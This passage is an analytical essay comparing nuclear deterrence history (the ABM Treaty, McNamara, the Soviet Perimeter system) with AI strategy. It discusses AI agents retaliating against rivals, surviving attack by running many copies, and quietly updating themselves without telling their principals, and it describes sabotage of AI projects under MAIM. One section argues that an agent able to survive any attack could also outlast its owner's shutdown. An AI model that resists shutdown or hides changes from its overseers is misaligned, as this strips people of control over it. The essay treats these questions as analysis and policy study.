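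Pimpale expects costs to fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which is the weak point in the argument. At the two launch companies he examines, research and administration make up half to two-thirds of spending, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold if AI eliminated both. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by two-thirds or more. Pimpale replies that the price of parts includes engineering labour too. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its materials may cost a few thousand. This example supports a large saving on some parts, but not yet a tenfold saving on a whole network of satellites and drones.

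Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An opinion piece from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that being first to develop AGI would bring so great an advantage that the logic of mutually assured destruction would no longer hold. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib answer that this depends on whether AGI can disarm a nuclear state. If it cannot, the winner of the race might fight proxy wars more successfully but still could not safely invade a nuclear rival. They are unsure whether AGI will be able to disarm a nuclear state, but note that warheads are a simple technology from the 1940s and that nobody can hack a weapon that isn't connected to a network.

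They worry more about how a frightened government might respond. It could let more people order a launch, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a global nuclear winter. Such measures protect the ability to retaliate but make an accident more likely, and a government might adopt them because it mistakenly believed its submarines were no longer safe.

On present evidence, well-designed submarines in the open ocean look secure for some years, and mobile missiles look less secure. But most arguments that these forces will survive depend on the defender having time to respond. Lalwani concedes that a sudden leap in AI could change this assessment.

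### What an AI agent would need in order to hit back

An AI agent can mostly threaten to withdraw or take something the other side uses, such as a contract, a payment or access to a shared system. It rarely has anything like a warhead. Suppose one shipping company's agent shuts its rival's agent out of the port's booking system. To retaliate, the second agent must still be running, still have accounts or permissions that matter, know who attacked it, and be able to reach something the attacker values. These requirements are close to Wohlstetter's hurdles, and an attacker would again look for the one its target is least able to meet. Cancelling one set of permissions could leave an agent unable to retaliate, as 120 bombs might have left the bombers.

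It is also harder to say how much damage would be enough to deter an attack by an AI agent. McNamara could count people and factories, but retaliation against an agent has to threaten things its principal would mind losing.

The principal can also hold the means of retaliation. The injured company can cancel contracts with its rival or sue it, even if its agent no longer works. This takes days or months, but retaliation doesn't have to be fast to deter, provided the principal can find out what happened. A missile submarine could stay submerged for months and still deter an attacker who expected it to fire eventually.

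A third party could hold the means of retaliation instead. Each company might leave a deposit with a bank and agree that an arbitrator can award it to the victim of sabotage. If sabotage would gain a company $100,000, and the arbitrator has an even chance of proving who did it, the deposit must be more than $200,000 to remove the expected profit. If the chance of proof is only 10 percent, the deposit must exceed $1 million. This arrangement can work even if neither agent survives an attack, but the evidence must survive and the arbitrator must be trustworthy. If every company in the port uses the same bank, anyone who breaks into it can take away all of their means of retaliation at once.

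### Why copies are not submarines

Software is easy to duplicate, so an agent could improve its chance of surviving a first strike by running in several places, though this may not by itself give it a second-strike capability. Suppose an attack destroys each of ten copies with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. The chance of losing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one survives is about 65 percent.

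Copies of the same program, however, usually have the same faults, and may depend on the same supplier or permissions. Suppose that half the time a shared flaw lets the attacker destroy all ten copies, and that otherwise the risks are independent as before. The chance that at least one survives falls to half of 65 percent, or about 33 percent. Without the shared flaw, a hundred copies would make survival almost certain, but with it, no number of copies could raise the chance above 50 percent.

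Some of that fall occurs because the flaw raises each copy's risk. A fairer comparison keeps each copy's total risk at 90 percent. The flaw still destroys every copy half the time, and the rest of the time each copy faces an independent risk of 80 percent. The chance that at least one survives is then 45 percent, so a shared flaw does harm even when it doesn't raise any individual copy's risk.

Submarines did better because finding one didn't help an attacker much in finding the next. They could still share a weakness, such as a noisy design or a narrow passage to the ocean, and a sensor that could detect submarines anywhere at sea would expose all of them together. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls the submarine force the most survivable part of the American arsenal but also the most brittle, because losing one vessel means losing all its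 missiles at once. Ten copies of an AI agent may be more like ten missiles in one submarine than ten submarines, because a single attack could disable them all.

Making the copies different from each other would reduce the shared risk but make them harder to predict. A copy that has changed its rules might survive the attack and then decline to retaliate, or retaliate against someone else. Letting outsiders inspect an agent could show a rival that a threat is real, but it could also show the rival which flaw to exploit. A government could reveal that its submarines existed without revealing where they were, but it is not clear that an agent could reveal enough of its code to prove its threat without also exposing its flaws.

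### An agent that its owners cannot switch off

A more basic objection is that nobody should want an AI agent to have a secure ability to retaliate. A rival's first strike may be physically the same as a shutdown by the agent's owner, since both take away the computers or permissions the agent needs. An agent that could still retaliate after anything a rival did to it could therefore also do so after anything its owner did to stop it.

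Nuclear forces could mostly avoid this conflict between survival and control. American submarines hid from the Soviet navy but still took orders from Washington, and a missile had no goals of its own. The conflict still arose to some extent. Wohlstetter noted that decentralizing control of widely scattered weapons would raise the risk of accidents.

A shutdown command that only the owner knows could keep a rival from switching the agent off, but it works only while the agent obeys, and owners most need to stop an agent that no longer does. They therefore need a method that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, and a rival who gained control of that method could use it too. That risk is a good reason to guard the method carefully, as governments guard launch codes, but not to do without it, because owners can replace an agent lost to sabotage far more easily than they can regain control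 of one they cannot stop.

An owner can make attacking its agent less profitable and still be able to turn the agent off. Wohlstetter's argument seems to weigh against keeping an agent easy to turn off, since an agent that is easy to destroy invites attack. But if the shipping company keeps its own records and can have a replacement running within an hour, it can keep doing business, and its rival gains little by disabling the agent. That lowers *h* in Schelling's game.

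The conflict will probably be sharpest in armed forces. A government that expects to lose contact with its headquarters in a war will want agents that keep working without that contact, for much the same reason that it put missiles in submarines. But it needs such agents less than the analogy suggests, because its existing forces, which people still control, can already retaliate for an attack on its AI systems.

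## Leaving both sides open to attack on purpose

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to leave nearly all of its territory undefended against the other's long-range missiles. The promise was unusual because a government that has made its missiles safe from attack will usually want to make its cities safe too. Much of the reasoning came from McNamara, who spent most of the 1960s resisting pressure to build a missile defence.

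### Why McNamara did not want to defend cities

By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building a ring of interceptor missiles around Moscow, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a system called Nike-X that would defend 25 cities. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara advised against trying to protect cities from a heavy Soviet attack. He assumed that the Soviet government wanted a second-strike capability as much as he did. If an American defence took that capability away, the Soviet Union would buy more missiles until it regained it, and Americans would be no safer.

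McNamara intended to respond to Soviet defences in the same way. He estimated that a full Soviet system would cost $20 to $25 billion. Over five or six years the United States had spent about $1.2 billion developing decoys and other devices to get missiles past a defence, and he believed it already had the technology to counter anything the Soviet Union was likely to build. The defence would cost 17 to 21 times as much as the United States had spent developing the means to defeat it, but this ratio exaggerates the attacker's advantage because it leaves out the cost of buying the new missiles.

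The Soviet Galosh interceptor cost at least $15 million by American estimates. American planners had once meant to fire three of their own early interceptors at each incoming missile. If Soviet planners did the same, stopping one warhead would take at least $45 million worth of interceptors. McNamara planned to deploy the Minuteman III, which carried three separately aimed warheads, so each missile would require at least another $135 million worth of Soviet interceptors, far more than the missile itself cost.

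The attacker could also choose where to strike. A defender with short-range interceptors had to divide them among its cities in advance, while the attacker could concentrate its warheads on a few. Or the attacker could explode them on the ground outside the defended areas and let the wind carry the fallout in.

These arguments show that defending cities was a poor use of money. A separate argument is that it was dangerous, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop a weakened retaliation. Suppose two countries, A and B, have 1,000 warheads each, and a first strike by either would destroy 90 percent of the other's warheads. A then builds a defence that can stop 100 warheads.

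| | Warheads B fires at A | Arrive without the defence | Arrive with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B strikes first | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| A strikes first and B retaliates | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The defence stops 100 warheads whichever side strikes first. If B strikes first, this hardly helps A, since the remaining 900 warheads are more than enough to destroy it. If A strikes first, the same interceptors let it escape retaliation altogether. In Schelling's game, the defence raises *h* for A. B can see this, so in a crisis it has a new reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

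No real defence would work this well, and a sensible leader would not risk the country on stopping all 100, but B's planners cannot assume A's leaders are sensible. McNamara said in San Francisco on 18 September 1967 that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case", and Soviet planners presumably thought so too.

Interceptors that protect missile silos help a country retaliate, which makes a first strike against it less attractive. McNamara estimated in his memorandum that a limited system costing about $4 billion could save 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles in a heavy attack, and could hold American deaths from a Chinese attack with 75 missiles below two million. In the San Francisco speech he announced such a "thin" system, aimed at China, but warned against anything heavier. A contemporary press report, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, priced the thin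 system at $5 billion. The University of Toronto's *18 September 1967* quotes his prediction that the Soviets would "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage".

That February, Kosygin had told reporters in London that a defence might cost more than an offensive force, but that its purpose was to save lives. McNamara tried to change his mind at Glassboro in June, but failed. The National Security Archive quotes McNamara that month on the "insane road" both countries were following. Five years later, Kosygin's government signed the treaty anyway. By then the United States was ahead in radar and computing, and fear of losing a race in defences probably influenced Soviet leaders more than McNamara's theory did.

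### What the treaty allowed

In Article I, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, each side promised to build no nationwide missile defence and to lay no groundwork for one. The second promise was important because the large radars took longest to build, and a country that already had them everywhere could have added interceptors quickly.

The treaty allowed each side two small sites. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one could protect the capital and the other a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into one regional defence. The text published by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace organisation, limits the site around the capital to a radius of 150 kilometres. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each, which left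 each side with at most 100 interceptors, and these could do little against thousands of warheads. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and closed the site in 1976, after a few months of operation.

Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* adds that the treaty banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side monitored the other without inspectors, using "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and a joint commission handled complaints. Both sides promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them.

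This was enough because nobody could build a nationwide defence quickly or in secret. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one stood far inland. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later tore the radar down. It never went into service, so the six-year wait for an admission did the United States little harm.

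### The case for defending people anyway

Donald Brennan, who added the word "mutual" to "assured destruction", thought it perverse for a government to prefer threatening Russian lives to saving American ones. He also doubted that every American defence would provoke an equal Soviet build-up of offensive weapons. Soviet leaders plainly liked defences, so the two governments might have agreed to limit their offensive missiles and protect their people.

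The years after 1972 partly support McNamara's argument that more defence would bring more offence. Both countries had almost no defences against missiles, yet they multiplied their warheads over the next decade, mostly by putting several on each missile. McNamara may have been right, but limiting defences did not lead either side to reduce its offensive forces.

Ronald Reagan took up the moral argument in March 1983, when he asked whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them. He proposed research, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative, into a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. In the same speech he conceded that a country with both defences and offensive missiles could look as if it were preparing to attack. In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze said that a new defence had to survive attack, and that adding to it had to cost less than the extra missiles needed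 to overcome it, a test close to McNamara's arithmetic. The United States had deployed no such defence when the Soviet Union dissolved.

Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* explains that either side could leave on six months' notice if the treaty "jeopardized its supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. He wanted protection from states such as North Korea, which might have a few missiles and less to lose than the Soviet Union had.

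The withdrawal tested McNamara's prediction, with mixed results. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed in May 2002 to cut their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, which does not suggest an arms race. The United States then built only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, too few to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. But in 2018 Putin presented several weapons designed to get around defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He blamed the American withdrawal for them, though he might have wanted them anyway.

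In January 2025 President Trump ordered the shield now called Golden Dome, meant to stop missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The American programmes that followed the 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had aimed at smaller threats such as North Korea. In May he put the cost at $175 billion and promised a working system by the end of his term, in January 2029. That same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a network of space interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles could cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. Congress provided roughly $25 billion for Golden Dome that summer, and in November the Space Force awarded its first contracts for prototype space interceptors. Russia and China jointly called the plan deeply destabilising. Cheaper satellite launches have reduced the defender's cost disadvantage since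 the 1960s, but on the budget office's figures a defence against hundreds of missiles still looks unaffordable.

### Keeping AI projects open to sabotage

The closest AI counterpart to the ABM Treaty is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the United States and China each leave their largest AI projects exposed to the other's sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

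*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals have reason to stop a state's superintelligence project before it is finished, because they are in danger whether it succeeds or fails. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence might use it to invent weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence, and a state that built one and lost control of it might endanger everyone. The paper also argues that rivals could stop the project, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that nobody can hide or defend against hypersonic missiles, and spies can get into most AI companies fairly easily. A government that understands this should expect to lose its project to sabotage, and so should not begin.

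They worry most about what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagine, for example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year, and a rival a few months behind might never catch up.

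Sabotage would follow a ladder, so that a government could show its alarm without going straight to war.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
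| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening things unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty as their model for preserving this threat. They want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and they think even a rumour of such a project could frighten a rival. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services. They recommend that companies guard their models well enough to stop terrorists, but they consider trying to keep out a superpower impractical and provocative.

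MAIM threatens a country's AI project, whereas mutually assured destruction threatened its people. Because the ABM Treaty left populations exposed, an attacker that provoked retaliation would have lost its own society. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts this difference. It describes MAIM as preemption, like the American attempts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and says that it needs neither a second strike nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage. That answers some objections, but the penalty is still weaker than the one that made nuclear deterrence work.

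### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

Counting data centres by satellite may not show how close a country is to superintelligence. Progress also depends on better algorithms, as Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials in Washington said it surprised them. A government might mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for dominance when the rival was only expanding its cloud services, or it might notice a new kind of model too late. If each side knows that the other may strike on weak evidence, each has reason to strike earlier, as in Schelling's game when *h* is large.

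Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Their first point holds only if governments would attack rival projects even without MAIM. If they would not, a policy of sabotage turns an intelligence mistake that might only have wasted money into an attack.

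Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to admit inspectors. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this is circular. A government has to know what its rival is doing before it can threaten to punish it, but the threat is supposed to be how it gets inspectors in. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, though that looks a lot like blackmail.

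Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many chips in one place. A foreign government can observe both, whereas research may become fully automated in steps too small to trigger a response. Drawing the line this early would delay many useful kinds of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier limits, so the two sides differ less on this point than their titles suggest.

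### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an attack may only delay a project, since its owner can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere. Abecassis adds that developers track a model's training closely and can restore a version saved before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the simulated crises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped either.

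Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and the project costs 5. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, the project is worth (1 − *s*) × 100 − 5, so the government gives up only if *s* is above 95 percent. If the attempt would also bring sanctions or other punishment equal to a loss of 50, whether or not sabotage succeeds, the government gives up once *s* exceeds 45 percent. When the prize is very large, punishment that goes beyond the project deters more than better sabotage does, but it also brings the two countries closer to war.

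Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a related objection that a government loses the same thing whether it stops its project or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a government determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They want MAIM to give governments a few years to work out how to verify an agreement, so a delay would count as a success.

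It would not help everyone equally. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. Sabotage that delayed the American project by eight months would have put China ahead, and the United States would then have had the stronger reason to attack. Sabotage would have to delay both sides at once to be stabilising.

The threat may also lack credibility. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that attacking an American project was more dangerous than letting it continue. One of the RAND critics argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country has the means, short of nuclear weapons, to carry out the basic threat. Better defences could make the threat even less credible. *Against racing to AGI*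 (2025) warns that if developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, governments would lose their milder options and could threaten only a missile attack.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of disaster may not be enough to restrain a race. In its nuclear case, *π* is the chance that a first strike disarms the other side, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of striking. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

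(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and *π* is one half, the prize must exceed 1,020. If *D* doubles, the prize must exceed 2,020, so worse retaliation makes a first strike less tempting. In the model's AI race, *D* is the damage from a superintelligence that nobody controls, and it does not affect the decision to go ahead. Waiting carries the same risk of disaster as going ahead, because the rival may build the system anyway.

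MAIM can be understood as an attempt to break that assumption, because waiting does reduce the danger if the player that waits can also sabotage the player that goes ahead. The practical question is therefore again how reliably sabotage works. Another model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), supports the more hopeful view that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it and armed forces want the capabilities it would ban.

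Work from 2026 also shows how unattractive deliberate exposure is to the leading country. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for an American strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems, with sanctions among the possible responses. The United States would then be trying to prevent the attacks that MAIM relies on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might instead reassure rivals about how it would use powerful AI, so that they have less reason to start a preventive war. It asks whether preserving a balance of AI capabilities would be a better bargain, and notes that the methods for verifying claims about AI systems do not yet exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, which is a reason to want some such arrangement in place before a crisis begins.

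Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that governments will want to interfere with each other's most advanced AI projects, but a much weaker case that this will deter anyone. A project's owner can often repair the damage, and may think success is worth several attempts. No government can yet be as confident that sabotage will work as each side could be in 1972 that the other's missiles would get through.

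### Whether AI agents could agree to stay exposed

An agreement between AI agents not to defend themselves could make sense for the same reason as the ABM Treaty. Suppose each of the two shipping companies' agents can have the other locked out of the port's booking system after catching it cheating. An agent that secretly became immune to the lockout could cheat without fear. If its rival suspected this, the rival would have reason to act first. Both companies might be better off if neither agent had such protection.

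AI agents that agreed to stay open to attack would have trouble checking that they all kept to the agreement. The radar at Krasnoyarsk was large enough to see from space and took years to build, whereas an agent could install a software update in seconds, perhaps without telling its own principal. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI has no equivalent. Inspecting the agents' code might help, but the code could change a minute later.

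It would also be hard to decide which updates to ban. In 1966, American analysts could not agree whether a Soviet network known as the Tallinn system was meant to shoot down bombers or missiles. This kind of ambiguity is far more common with software, because an update that stops a rival's attack often stops a criminal's too. No sensible company would promise to leave a known security flaw in its agent open, because anyone who found the flaw could exploit it, whereas cities without missile defences were exposed mainly to the few governments that had long-range missiles.

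The companies could avoid this by placing the vulnerability outside the agents' software. Each company could fix every flaw in its own agent, but the port could still suspend bookings, and would suspend both agents whenever either company showed evidence of sabotage. An agent could not remove the port's power by rewriting itself. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a similar idea for states, joint off-switches. Because a suspension stops both agents, neither company gains an advantage by asking for it first, although a company that was losing business anyway might ask for it out of spite.

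A company could still make the suspension harmless by quietly moving its business to another port, which would be the equivalent of building a missile defence. But ships and cargo are much easier to see than software, so each company could watch for such a move in public shipping records without the other's permission.

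## Automating retaliation

Weapons that survive a first strike deter little if the attacker expects nobody to fire them. Once a country has been destroyed, retaliating saves none of its people, so its leader might choose not to. In 1972 the Soviet leadership heard a briefing on a hypothetical American attack that would have killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a general who was present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary, "trembled" when it was his turn to push a button and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

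An attacker might also kill the leaders before they could order retaliation, which strategists call decapitation. David Hoffman, a journalist and author of the history *The Dead Hand*, explains why the Soviets feared this in Daily Kos' *If you would understand anything, observe its beginning and its development* (2009). In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that made the Soviet leadership a target, and American officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. NATO was also preparing to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin feared they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

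A leader in that position could launch on a warning that might be false, or wait and perhaps die before giving the order. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet planners considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Their radars could not detect American missiles early enough, and they expected many of their own missiles to survive an attack. They chose to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. This made a false alarm less dangerous, but someone still had to be alive to give the order, a problem that Perimeter addressed.

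### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter was a Soviet system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership or cut it off. Accounts differ in places, but most describe the following steps.

1. **Activation.** In peacetime the missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably confer, and could send a "preliminary command". This opened the channels for a launch order and let a reserve command post give one under certain conditions. Because it was not itself an order to launch, Podvig thinks that leaders would not have needed to be very sure of an attack to send it.
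2. **Signs of attack.** Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, list radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors.
3. **Loss of contact.** The system tested whether the lines to the General Staff still worked. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* relays a report that it would shut down if they did and no further sign of attack came for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour.
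4. **The duty crew.** Three or four officers sat in a concrete globe buried deep under a small town outside Moscow. By Hoffman's account, they had to confirm that the leadership had activated the system, that the lines were dead and that nuclear weapons had exploded. They could then launch.
5. **Command rockets.** A buried antenna sent the order to rockets that carried radio transmitters, up to 600 miles away. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, explains that these would fly over the missile fields for 30 minutes, broadcasting orders that could fire the missiles without any help from their crews.

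The Soviet armed forces tested the chain on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw what seemed an unremarkable test. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had helped to perfect the system, which went on combat duty in 1985.

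### How automatic it was

The main disagreement is about the role of the people in the bunker. Blair, who interviewed Russian designers and operators of the system, wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". Hoffman calls the officers a "human firewall". He says Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version, the real "Dead Hand", but concluded that leaving the decision to computers was too risky.

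These accounts are compatible if the crew had orders to follow a checklist. An officer who must launch whenever three lights come on can physically refuse, but he adds little judgement to the system. Podvig, who relies partly on a book by Yarynich, says no outsider knows how much freedom the crew had.

The evidence about the fully automatic version is better. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system, which leaders would switch on in a crisis after notifying the enemy. He would hardly have written this if Perimeter, which went on duty that year, could already retaliate automatically. Podvig concludes from such documents that the idea lacked support among Soviet leaders and that the Soviet system never operated fully automatically.

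Less is known about Perimeter today. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was still modernising it. In 2022, *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, a website that follows the arsenal, reported a test of a Sirena-M command missile in June and new command missiles at Yur'ya in August. Russia evidently still maintains rockets that can relay launch orders, but that does not establish who or what decides to launch one.

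### Whether it calmed Soviet leaders

Thompson (2009) argues in the *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* that Perimeter existed partly to restrain the Soviet side. One informant said its point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Yarynich told Thompson that the system was "very, very nice".

The argument is that a leader with an ambiguous warning and ten minutes to decide could activate Perimeter and wait. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and no retaliation. If it was real, retaliation could go ahead without him. He would lose many missiles by waiting, but Soviet planners were prepared for that. Podvig cites a document which assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

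Perimeter was secret, however, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. Hoffman considers the secrecy a dangerous mistake, and Yarynich agreed. An American president who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation might have tried it, and would have learned of Perimeter only when the missiles arrived. Hoffman guesses that Soviet leaders feared the Americans would target the system if they knew about it, though he admits he has no proof.

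Perimeter could not have deterred Washington because it was secret, but it could still have reassured Soviet leaders, since only they had to know about it. The evidence that it did is thin and comes from people who worked on the system. Perimeter also entered service two years after the alarms of 1983, so it was not available when it might have mattered most. Announcing it might not have achieved much. Podvig recalls that Americans were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and they could have doubted a claim about a hidden bunker for the same reasons.

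### Commanders with authority in advance

The United States dealt with the danger of decapitation mainly through predelegation, authorising military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Blair calls this the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry". The conditions resembled Perimeter's, notably lost contact with the national authorities and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair dates such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s.

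A commander with this authority can use his own judgement, which may prevent a launch triggered by a faulty sensor. But every additional commander is another person who might launch without good reason. If ten commanders each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the combined risk that year would be about 1 percent. Perimeter needed fewer people and left them less to decide.

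In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider its own Dead Hand. In a passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, they wrote that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones would otherwise leave too little time to respond before an attack destroyed the command system.

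Their argument is strongest for a country whose weapons would not survive the attack. American submarines can retaliate hours or days later, so they need someone with the authority to order retaliation more than a fast computer, and predelegation can give someone that authority. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, similarly expects governments to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are of their second-strike capability. He also notes that an AI system for recognising a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulations, because there have been hardly any real attacks.

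### Experiments on automated threats

Schelling compared brinkmanship to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat has the same effect. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin warns NATO not to attack his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but does not mention nuclear weapons.

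Respondents then read a version in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does either. In some versions he would make the final decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's sensors detected the missiles or aircraft.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought it more likely than not that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, whether automated or under Putin's control, 56 percent did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Compared with the threat that left Putin in control, the automated threat raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and of an accidental launch by 13 points. It also raised the share of respondents strongly opposed to crossing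 the line from 11 to 20 percent.

The wording may have exaggerated the contrast because it included an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

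In October 2024 they gave all the versions to 117 members of the British Parliament, with these average results:

| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

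The politicians did not find the automated threat significantly more believable or think an accident was significantly more likely. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought that giving in to a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

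So automation may strengthen a threat somewhat, but the effect was small among the people closest to a real decision. The scenario also made the automated threat easier to believe, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Nobody in the West could have confirmed that about Perimeter. The results provide little evidence about whether a Dead Hand would deter a nuclear attack, because Putin's hypothetical system protected an invasion, whereas Perimeter was meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

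### When a safer deterrent makes war more likely

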